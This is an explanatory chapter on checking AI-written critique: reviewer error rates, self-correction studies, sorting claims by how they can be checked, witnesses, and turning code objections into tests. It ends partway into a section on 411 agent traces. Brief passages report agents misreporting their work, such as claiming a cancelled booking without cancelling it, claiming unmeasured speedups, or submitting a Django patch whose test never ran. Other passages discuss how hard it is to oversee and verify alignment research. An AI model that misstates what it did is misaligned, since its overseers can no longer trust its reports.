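# Checking critique against tests, derivations and sources, and reviewing work that cannot be checked

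## Critique with and without an outside check

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now review work as well as produce it. They comment on software changes, look for gaps in proofs and point out weak passages in reports and research papers. Their comments tend to be fluent and specific whether or not they are right, so reading a comment more closely often does little to show whether it is correct. That usually requires an outside check, such as running the program or consulting the cited source.

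Suppose a programmer writes a function that takes a list of numbers and returns their average. A reviewer objects that it fails on an empty list, because it divides by the length of the list, which is then zero. The function is the *artifact*, the thing under review. An artifact can also be a patch, a proof, a report or a paper. A *claim* is one statement, in the artifact or in a review of it, that a person can judge separately from the rest. The reviewer's objection is a claim. It is also a *critique*, because it names something specific that is wrong, missing or unsupported and gives a reason. The *ground truth* is the fact against which the critique is scored, in this case whether the function fails on an empty list.

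Someone now runs the function on an empty list, and it stops with a division error. That run is an *outside check*, a procedure whose result does not depend on the reviewer's opinion. The objection is now a *grounded critique*, one backed by a check result that bears on the disputed point. The empty list is a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that shows the error and that anyone can check without judging the whole function. If the function had returned zero, the objection would have been wrong, even if its reasoning was sensible.

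The failure may not count as a defect if the programmer never meant the function to receive an empty list, and running the code again will not reveal what the programmer meant. A claim is *groundable* when an outside check available to the reviewer could settle it. The patch-review experiments under "Testing claims about code" centre on this property. The broader term *external signal* covers any information that reaches a reviewer from outside its own reasoning, including check results, measurements and later events.

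### Four error rates

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 artifacts, of which 40 are defective and 60 sound, and may leave a case undecided.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound | 12 | 42 | 6 | 60 |

*Catch* is the share of defective artifacts that the reviewer rejects (30/40, or 0.75). *Over-rejection* is the share of sound artifacts that it rejects (12/60, or 0.20). *Coverage* is the share of all artifacts on which it gives a verdict (90/100, or 0.90). *Risk* is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The reviewer wrongly accepted 6 artifacts and wrongly rejected 12, so its risk is 18/90, or 0.20. Because risk excludes undecided cases, a reviewer can lower its risk by declining the hard cases, but this also lowers its coverage.

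Catch means little by itself, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a catch of 1. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, judge 500 plans in Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle in which unrelated words replace the usual names of the actions. GPT-4 rejected 395 of the 397 faulty plans, a catch above 0.99, but it also rejected 100 of the 103 sound ones, so its rejections were almost no evidence that a plan was faulty.

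The chance that a rejection is right also depends on how common defects are. In the example above, 30 of the 42 rejections are right. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same catch and over-rejection rates, reviewed 100 artifacts of which only 5 were defective. It would reject about 4 defective artifacts and 19 sound ones, so roughly five in six rejections would be wrong.

### Asking a model to correct itself

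Early experiments on machine critique often had a model review its own answers, on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this hypothesis to work by Saunders and colleagues in 2022. Similarly, many problems in computer science are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, then feedback on that answer, then a revision. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) and RCI (Kim and colleagues, 2023) followed similar cycles, and both groups reported large gains on reasoning tasks.

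Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced those gains to the use of correct answers. In Reflexion and RCI, the experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model got it right, so the model could revise wrong answers but never spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the effect by using the answer key to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The second gain is less impressive because repeated guessing works well on multiple-choice questions. Stechly and colleagues point out that on a question with *n* options, even a very simple program that never repeats an answer succeeds after at most *n* − 1 rejections.

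The researchers then removed the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds, judging for itself whether to keep its answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly to 74.7% on GSM8K and sharply to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA. On samples of 200 questions, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K and from 82.0% to 80.0% on CommonSenseQA. Rewording the review prompt did not prevent the drop in the two other models the team tested. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right.

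Huang and colleagues identified two further ways to overstate the value of critique. The first is to start with a weak prompt. Self-Refine had seemed to help a great deal on a task of writing text that includes a list of given words, but its feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With those instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The second is to compare methods that use different numbers of responses. In a debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Three copies debating for two rounds used nine responses and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, whereas a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Agreement in a debate is also not a check, since copies that share an error can agree on it.

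None of this shows whether the models failed to notice their mistakes or failed to repair them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words or tracking objects as they change hands, and marked the first faulty step, if any, in each. For four of the five kinds, human annotators without special expertise marked the steps and agreed almost perfectly. Five models then had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was correct 52.87% of the time.

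In the second half of the experiment, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error, and the model rewrote the faulty step and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the solutions with wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the experimenters picked the step at random. Up to 11% of the solutions with right answers became wrong, though most puzzles had only 45 such solutions to measure this on. The main obstacle was therefore finding the error. However, the location also reveals that an error exists, and in practice a reviewer has neither piece of information unless some check provides it.

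### Putting a check into the loop

An answer key is useful only in an experiment, because anyone who has it does not need the model. An outside check can run on a new problem whose answer nobody knows. Stechly and colleagues chose three tasks that allow such a check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and a few lines of code can evaluate any proposed expression. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour, and a program can inspect every connection. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and an established plan validator can check the moves one by one.

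On 100 problems of each kind, GPT-4 proposed a solution and a verifier judged it. If the verifier rejected the solution, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds, with the earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. The verifier was either GPT-4 itself or the program, which is *sound*, meaning it never passes a wrong solution. In these tests it never rejected a right one either. The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-4 received only the original question each time, until the program accepted an answer.

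| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 as verifier | Program as verifier, replying only right or wrong | Up to 15 fresh attempts, program accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-verification made results worse in three of the four tasks. The worst results came from rejecting correct answers. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, went on to worse ones and ran out of rounds. Blocksworld was the exception, with GPT-4 rejecting only about 15% of correct plans. Perhaps more surprisingly, the last column shows that a model that guesses again without criticism does about as well as one told it was wrong, provided that a reliable program picks out the right guess. Without that program, repeated guessing helps little,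 since a majority vote over 15 answers barely changed the scores.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters much less than whether the verdict is sound. Their results support this for three tasks but not for Blocksworld, where pointing to the first faulty move raised the score from 60% to 87%. All the results come from one 2023 model, GPT-4.

Few reviewers have a program that can decide the whole question. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for the more common situation, in which a tool can supply relevant evidence. The model first answers from memory. It then checks whether the answer is plausible and true, and where it needs evidence it writes a request to a tool, such as a search query or a program for an interpreter. The system inserts the tool's output into the text, and the model continues its critique. If the model concludes that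 the answer is correct, the process stops. Otherwise the model writes a new answer from the question, the old answer and the critique, then critiques the new answer. For factual questions, the search tool returned at most 400 characters from the top web page, and the model could correct itself up to three times.

Gou and colleagues also ran the same prompts without the tool, so the model had to make up the evidence it would have looked up. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT with search gained an average of 7.7 points in F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. Without search, it gained 2.3. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it.

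The tool helped less with arithmetic. The model wrote a program to solve a word problem, and the interpreter returned either an error message or the computed value. On GSM8K, ChatGPT rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. On another set, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points with or without it. This is plausibly because running a program shows whether it runs and what number it produces, but not whether it answers the question in the exercise. *CRITIC* also tested toxic language, and the chance of a toxic continuation from ChatGPT fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. That result is weaker evidence of improvement because the same automatic scoring service supplied the critiques and graded the final text.

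Kamoi and colleagues surveyed this literature up to May 2024 and sorted the experiments by whether they used information that a real user would lack, such as the answer key, and whether the first answer was the best the model could have given. A method that allows web search only for the critique may be useful, but its gains do not show that critique improved anything, since the model could have searched before giving its first answer. After setting aside the unfair comparisons, they found no major study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers reliably improved them in general tasks.

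The survey did find three situations in which correction works. The first is when reliable outside feedback is available, for example from a code interpreter. The second is when the model has been trained on feedback at large scale, often with more than 100,000 examples. The third is when the task's answers are unusually easy to verify. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name in its answer by asking itself where that person was born, which is an easier question than the original. According to the survey, the main difficulty throughout was producing reliable feedback, and models used such feedback well when they had it.

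### Models trained to reason at length

Most of those experiments used models that answered more or less directly. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These chains often include self-checking. The general claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds.

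Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five newer models to revise their answers with no outside information. Pooled across the models, revision raised the score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula: DeepSeek V3.1 went from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. A model can check such an answer in its own text by substituting the values into the formula, much as a program would. No model changed more than 2.1% of its SAT answers from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, the highest such rate was 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall score there fell slightly. This extends the survey's finding about easily verified tasks to stronger models. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote using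 equal compute, so the objection about unequal effort still stands.

Proofs are harder to check because the reviewer has to follow an argument. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, list its errors and gaps, remove unjustified complaints from the list and revise the proof, all without tools. The system accepted a proof only after it passed five consecutive reviews. With any of three leading models of the time, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those models had scored between 21% and 38% when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of critique, because each extra step also let the model do more reasoning. Huang and Yang describe their verifier as quite reliable but do not measure how often it catches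 errors or rejects sound proofs.

Training can improve a model's ability to find errors, which Tyen and colleagues identified as the bottleneck. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that, at first, a model that had just written a proof still tended to declare it correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had mathematicians grade proofs as sound, slightly flawed or broken, and trained the verifier to predict the grade. But a verifier could predict a low grade correctly while inventing the errors that supposedly justified it, so they trained another model to judge whether the reported errors existed. By that model's scoring, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Finally, they rewarded the proof writer partly for grading its own work accurately. Its proofs then improved over successive rounds of self-review, and mathematicians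 scored its best work at 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The mathematicians' grades used to train the verifier are also an external signal, but they enter during training instead of during review.

Learning to check solutions may also help a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to verify their own solutions solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better.

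The habit of overturning right answers, by contrast, has persisted. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with publicly available weights, some of them trained for reasoning. Unaided revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Two rates explain the mixed picture. *Harm* is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and *recovery* is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If *A* is the accuracy before revision, then

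change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × recovery − *A* × harm.

When reviewing its own answers on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points, but only because it started low, at 17.4%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 80% would lose about 8 points, and the break-even point is near 65%. The more accurate a model is at the start, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before self-review lowers its score. Zhang's runs also varied in their settings, and some cut the reasoning short, so the counts of models depend as much on those settings as on the models themselves.

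Self-checking passages in long reasoning improve accuracy less than their length suggests. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reflections that eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. They took up between 17% and 48% of the text and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. The method does not count errors that a model corrects before its first answer, which may be where much of the useful checking happens. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models recovered from errors that experimenters had planted in their reasoning, even without special training to reason.

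Whether a model corrects an error may depend partly on whose error it is. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often corrected a mistake when it came from someone else but let the same kind of mistake pass in their own output. Adding just the word "Wait" after the faulty passage led to a correction in many cases, which suggests that the models could correct their own mistakes but weren't using that ability.

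Open-ended work has seen the least progress. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test reflection. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and one right answer, and none could be copied from a known test. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after the models reflected on their failures, but it could hardly have fallen, because the experimenters kept the valid questions and told the models which ones had failed. Even with that help, the second attempt broke the same rule as the first in 97 of 120 cases, and models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others. Three of the eight models graded the questions, and their combined grades agreed only moderately with those of human judges, so the exact rates are uncertain.

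## Deciding which claims can be checked

Most artifacts contain some claims that a reviewer could test in a minute and others that nobody can test. A single verdict on the whole artifact hides that difference, so it helps to separate the claims first and identify which ones an outside check could settle.

### Four questions about each claim

The reviewer splits the artifact into claims that can each be true or false on their own. "The new version is faster and uses no more memory" contains two claims, and timing the new version checks only the first. But splitting can also make flawed work look better than it is. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained models on checklists of single requirements, with another model marking each item. Averaging many marks can cancel out marking errors, but it can also reward incomplete answers. Similarly, a reviewer who finds nine out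 of ten claims sound still can't trust the conclusion if it depends on the tenth.

For each claim, the reviewer then asks four questions:

- What observation would show that it is false?
- Who could make that observation?
- What would it cost?
- Is it safe to make?

Some claims are too vague to check. No observation can contradict "the program handles large files well" until someone says how large the files are and what counts as well. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes automatic checkers for tasks done by AI agents, sensibly marks a requirement as unchecked, instead of inventing a criterion for it, when no available evidence could show whether an agent met it.

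The second question matters because an author can sometimes test a claim that the reviewer cannot. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) describes a proposed code change whose author claimed a 7,400-fold speedup but included no benchmark code. The author could perhaps have repeated the measurement, but a reader of the description could not. An author's statement that something happened is also weaker evidence than a record of it. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so *Veritas* relies on the database wherever the database can settle the matter.

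The effort needed to check a claim varies widely between fields. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), code needs an environment in which it can run, engineering designs need resource-intensive solvers or slow simulators, and healthcare answers often need human experts. Even in mathematics, comparing a final answer with a known one may take little computing, while checking the steps takes a great deal. A reviewer without the time or resources to check every claim should start with those that the conclusion depends on.

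### Six kinds of claim

The answers to these questions sort claims into six kinds, according to what would settle them.

| What settles the claim | Example | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Running something | "The function accepts an empty list." | Run it on an empty list. |
| Derivation | "Four times as many samples halve the standard error." | Work out the result again from the premises. |
| Looking up a source | "The 2019 trial enrolled 400 patients." | Open the trial report and find the number. |
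| Repeating a measurement | "The alloy melts at 1,340 °C." | Melt new samples and measure again. |
| A later event | "The bridge will open by March." | Write down the prediction and wait. |
| Judgement alone | "The essay gives minor objections too much space." | Ask several qualified readers for their reasons. |

Repeating a measurement is similar to running something, but measurements vary between attempts, so a single repetition rarely settles the claim. The best check on a derivation is usually a *re-derivation*, in which the reviewer works from the premises without following the author's steps. Looking up a source settles only what the source contains. If a trial report gives the wrong number of patients, a claim can match the report and still be false.

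Some claims that rest on judgement are more doubtful than others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which do not. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because the rule is hard to write down, but people do it reliably. On other fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies, human judgement can be systematically wrong.

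In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between empirical science and what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism. Scientists also have to interpret their results, but a disputed interpretation often makes a further prediction that someone can test. In conceptual research, people think and argue, but no later result shows who was right. So it helps to ask what a claim predicts before treating it as a matter of judgement. The section "Reviewing work that has no checkable answer" covers how to rate arguments that can't be tested this way.

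### Witnesses

A reviewer can often show that an answer is wrong without being able to confirm a correct one. For example, a reader who cannot confirm a 50-page proof may still see that one line does not follow from the line before. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry to compare models in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They call a domain *witness-admitting* if wrong answers in it contain errors that a verifier can confirm by reading only a short excerpt.

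Claims in mathematics and much of programming can largely be checked, but questions of taste cannot. Claims that something exists are also hard to check when the author gives no example. If someone claims that some input crashes a program, a long search that finds no such input does not refute the claim.

In this method a critique always comes with a witness, and it takes one of three forms:

- An *incorrectness* critique points to a specific error in the answer, for instance with a counterexample.
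- An *ill-posedness* critique attacks the question, for instance by giving two readings of it that lead to different answers.
- An *obscurity* critique points to a gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified step, that prevents anyone from checking the answer with reasonable effort.

A verifier whose effort is capped then returns a verdict of upheld, rejected or unresolved. The method requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. If the verifier meets this requirement, an upheld incorrectness critique proves that the answer contains an error, because nothing elsewhere in the answer can invalidate a real counterexample.

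If nobody produces a witness, the answer may be right, but the critics may also have been too weak or stopped too early. Even a rejected critique is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because under the rules Marro and colleagues used, judges reject a critique that names the wrong error even if the answer contains a different one. An upheld obscurity critique also counts against an answer, although an obscure answer may be correct.

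Marro and colleagues therefore call an answer *critique-resilient*, instead of correct, when no critic in a given group has produced a critique of incorrectness or obscurity that the verifier upheld within its budget. Better critics or a larger budget could change an answer's status.

Computability theory has a sharper version of the same asymmetry. A set is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes and says whether an item belongs to it. It is *confirmable* if a procedure eventually accepts every member but may run forever on everything else. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) compares the second case to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. Programs that eventually stop form a confirmable set, since anyone can run such a program until it stops. But no general procedure can tell whether a program still running after a year will ever stop.

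### A trial with eight models

Marro and colleagues tested their method on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and other leading systems of late 2025. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models then looked for faults, and a single upheld critique of the question or the answer removed the question. Each model had up to five attempts per area. The four strongest models produced a valid question in all 44 areas, while GPT-3.5 did so in only 8.

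Each surviving question went to the other seven models. The model that wrote it either accepted each answer or critiqued it, and the two models could then debate for up to five turns each. The other six models voted on the dispute. If their verdict was unanimous, it stood. Otherwise, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science judged only the disputed point.

The trial yielded 1,897 usable pairings of a question with an answering model. In 78 of them, the model gave no answer and lost. Each of the other answers had one model assigned to criticise it. These critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to the other 618, and the judges unanimously upheld 566 of those objections. In total, 1,226 answers counted as critique-resilient. Nearly all of these survived because their critic raised no objection, so their status depends heavily on how good that critic was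 at finding errors.

A further analysis gives some idea of how many errors went undetected. GPT-5.4, a stronger model from outside the trial, compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and judged 160 pairs (4.2%) incompatible, meaning at least one answer in each must be wrong. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors survive as models improve. The low rate may also mean that strong models make the same errors, since identical wrong answers do not contradict each other.

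To rank the models, the researchers treated each result as a contest between a model and a question. If *β* is the model's strength and *θ* the question's difficulty, then

probability that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β* − *θ*)).

When the two are equal, the answer has an even chance. The fitted values correctly predicted 92.2% of held-out results, compared with 64.6% for a baseline that ignored which model was answering. The ranking also resembled those from three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. This comparison is a fairly easy test, because the strongest and weakest models were far apart.

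The trial also supports the idea that judging an alleged error is easier than avoiding one. GPT-5.4 marked only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95% of its verdicts on critiques. These figures measure agreement with a stronger model, which can itself be wrong, rather than accuracy. Replacing the human adjudicators with any one of the models barely changed the rankings, but few cases had gone to them.

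### Where the sorting is disputed

People do not always agree on which claims can be checked. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had two annotators per field, with degrees in the relevant fields, judge whether claims from model-written paragraphs were "scientifically check-worthy". The annotators agreed on 77% of the 958 claims, but they would have agreed on roughly two-thirds by chance, since both said yes to most of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29 overall, ranging from 0.43 in the physical sciences and mathematics to 0.17 in the arts and humanities.

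Both annotators accepted a claim that micropores are smaller than 2 nanometres and rejected one about how motivated hospital staff are. They disagreed on a claim that silver nanoparticles make "superior" antibacterial coatings for implants, which leaves open what the coatings are superior to. They also disagreed on a claim that migration caused by climate change can lead to conflict, because one annotator counted any social tension as conflict and the other found the word too vague. More precise wording would probably have removed both disagreements. The annotators also differed on whether a historical fact about ancient Athens counts as scientific, which is a separate question from whether it can be checked. The kappa of 0.29 therefore probably understates how well people agree on checkability.

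Even when both annotators accepted a claim as check-worthy and read the same reference material, they agreed on whether the material supported it in only 72% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30.

Fields also differ in how often checking can settle whether a claim is right. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing models. More than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid, compared with 30% in physics and between 22% and 27% in engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* labelled most of the remaining statements in physics, engineering and the humanities "uncertain" rather than "invalid". More than a third of the reference answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine were wrong, but a careful reviewer could usually establish that they were.

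Some researchers use the term "semi-verifiable", in different senses, for the area between what can be checked and what cannot. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses it for training in which a model, rather than a fixed check such as a software test, judges each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, apply it to whole domains, such as philosophy and poetry, that have standards but no mechanical way to apply them. Their system breaks an answer into the decisions that led to it and checks, for example, whether the options at each decision are distinct and whether any are missing. These checks can expose a hidden assumption, but they cannot show that the conclusion is right.

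Neither use of the term helps much in deciding whether an individual claim can be checked. A list of criteria for medical advice might include "gives the correct maximum dose", which a reviewer can look up, and "sounds reassuring", which is a matter of judgement. Sorting the criteria one by one is more useful than labelling the whole domain.

Missing information can also make a claim look more subjective than it is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls tasks "ideally verifiable" if they have one right answer once someone supplies the missing context. The dispute about the empty list is an example, since the programmer can settle it.

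*CAPE* (2025) goes further and proposes that a property is verifiable whenever there is a fact of the matter. It cites experiments in which models given an expert's reference answer largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry and economics were correct. For a reviewer, however, it matters more whether a check is available. A reviewer of new work seldom has a reference answer, and agreement between models does not show that the reference is right. Some facts also cannot be checked by anyone. A definite number of people crossed London Bridge on a given day in 1850, but if nobody counted them, no check will recover that number.

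### Outcomes that are unsafe to observe

For some claims, the most informative observation would cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin calls tasks with this problem "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a failure may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

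There are often intermediate steps. Griffin gives the example of training an AI system to make money. It could trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and eventually try to raise the value of a whole company. Each stage is more direct and riskier than the one before, and a developer can learn from the early stages before much is at stake.

Griffin is concerned with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For a system much more capable than humans, there may be no intermediate step that is both safe and informative enough. Developers cannot release a dangerous system, observe a catastrophe and then correct the design.

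Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. A reviewer can repeat such a test, but the claim that its result predicts how a more capable system will behave after release is separate and, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, difficult to judge. In most fields, experiments or practical experience eventually expose a mistaken judgement, but here an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

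Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, and that automating this part would help people find and test better ways to evaluate the rest. The disagreement depends largely on how well findings about current systems apply to much more capable ones, which Griffin also treats as an open question. A reviewer can still separate measurements, such as "the model gave no dishonest answers in 1,000 tests", from predictions, such as "the model will be honest after release", which may be unsafe to test directly.

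### A ten-sentence example

Claims that a code change makes a program faster are common and often poorly supported. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) examined 1,343 such changes proposed by AI coding agents and found that 57.3% came with reasoning alone or no evidence. Of the 82 changes that the researchers timed, 32 made the program faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. Agents seem to be measuring more often. According to *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), they used to cite benchmarks less often than human programmers, but by the second quarter of 2026 the two groups cited them almost equally often, about 60% of the time.

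Suppose a programmer submits the following report on a program that searches log files.

| | Sentence | Settled by | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The change makes the program 30% faster. | Measurement | Time both versions on files that users actually search. |
| 2 | On our 50 benchmark files, the mean run time fell from 8.0 to 5.6 seconds. | Measurement | Run both versions several times on the same files and machine. |
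| 3 | That is a reduction of 30%. | Derivation | Divide the time saved by the old time. |
| 4 | The new version passes all 212 existing tests. | Running something | Run the tests. |
| 5 | Its output is the same as before for every valid log file. | Running something | Compare the outputs on many files and look for a difference. |
| 6 | It parses each distinct date only once and then reuses the result. | Running something | Count the calls to the date parser. |
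| 7 | A file with *n* lines and *k* distinct dates therefore needs *k* parses instead of *n*. | Derivation | Derive both numbers again from how each version works. |
| 8 | According to the date library's manual, several threads can safely share a parsed date. | Source | Open the manual for the version in use. |
| 9 | The change will cut next month's server bill by at least 10%. | Later event | Record the prediction and compare the bills. |
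| 10 | The gain is worth the extra complexity. | Judgement | Ask the people who will maintain the code. |

Sentence 1 needs clarification before anyone measures it. If "30% faster" means each search takes 30% less time, the program can handle about 43% more files per hour, but some readers will take the phrase to mean 30% more. Sentence 1 is also broader than sentence 2. The change exploits repeated dates, which may be common in the benchmark files but not in the files users search.

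One file with a different output refutes the claim in sentence 5. A thousand matching files make the claim more plausible but do not prove it. A proof would require a derivation about the code, which may take more work than the change is worth. "Testing claims about code" explains how to build tests that are likely to find a difference.

Checking sentence 6 gives strong evidence about sentence 1. In *Below the Stopwatch*, 28 of the 34 timed changes whose claimed mechanism showed up in the measurements made the program faster, compared with only 4 of the other 48. Sentence 7 follows from sentence 6 only if every line contains exactly one date and the old version parsed each date, and the report mentions neither condition.

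The reviewer can confirm sentence 8 from the manual, but the manual may be wrong about the library. The reviewer would have to test separately whether threads can in fact share dates safely. Sentence 9 is difficult to check because the bill could fall for reasons unrelated to the change, such as lower prices or fewer users. The reviewer could ask the programmer to state in advance how the comparison will allow for these. Measuring processor time would give an earlier indication but would not replace checking the bill.

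Comparing outputs on copies of old files should come before the direct test of sentence 9, which is to release the new version to everyone. If sentence 5 or the manual is wrong, a release could give users incorrect search results for a month, while the comparison carries no such risk. Sentence 10 remains a judgement after all the other checks, although their results may change it. The final verdicts on all ten sentences appear in "Measuring a reviewer's errors and reporting what was checked".

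## Testing claims about code

A reviewer can often check an objection to code by running the program. But someone has to turn the objection into a test, and a faulty test can be as misleading as a mistaken opinion.

### Turning an objection into a test

Django is a Python framework for building websites. Its `isnull` filter finds database records in which a field is empty when passed `True`, and records in which the field is not empty when passed `False`. The developers wanted the filter to raise an error for any other value. An AI agent added a check that raises the error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the check accepts 1 when it should raise an error. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how a plausible patch can leave out required behaviour.

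A reviewer who suspects the mistake can settle the matter in five steps:

1. State the disputed behaviour: "The filter raises an error when it receives the number 1." An objection such as "the type check looks fragile" is too vague to test.
2. Write a test from the specification. The test passes 1 to the filter and expects an error, because the developers asked for one. A reviewer who works out the expected result from the patch may copy its mistake.
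3. Run the test on the old code. It should fail because the old filter accepts 1. A failure caused by a missing package or a typing error in the test does not count.
4. Run the test on the new code. Here it fails again.
5. Find out whether the change is responsible. If the filter still accepts 1, the patch has left out required behaviour. If the test now fails because the database is unreachable, the result has no bearing on the patch.

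The third step is the *fail-first rule*. A test that already passes on the old code cannot show that the patch added anything. To check whether the patch broke something, a reviewer needs other tests that passed on the old code and should still pass.

The same comparison helps with static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, two correct patches would have failed static analysis because of faults already in the old code.

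The agent had written a test that would have exposed the defect in the Django patch, because it passed 1 to the filter and expected an error. But the agent never got the test to run. Its test command found no tests, and the agent submitted the patch anyway.

### An experiment with 411 agent records

Guo and colleagues studied when a weak model can reliably review the work of a stronger one. They collected 411 *traces*, each a record of an agent's attempt at a programming task, including its patch and usually its test output and closing summary. Most of the tasks came from versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers labeled every trace as acceptable or defective by running SWE-bench's official tests, which the agent never sees.

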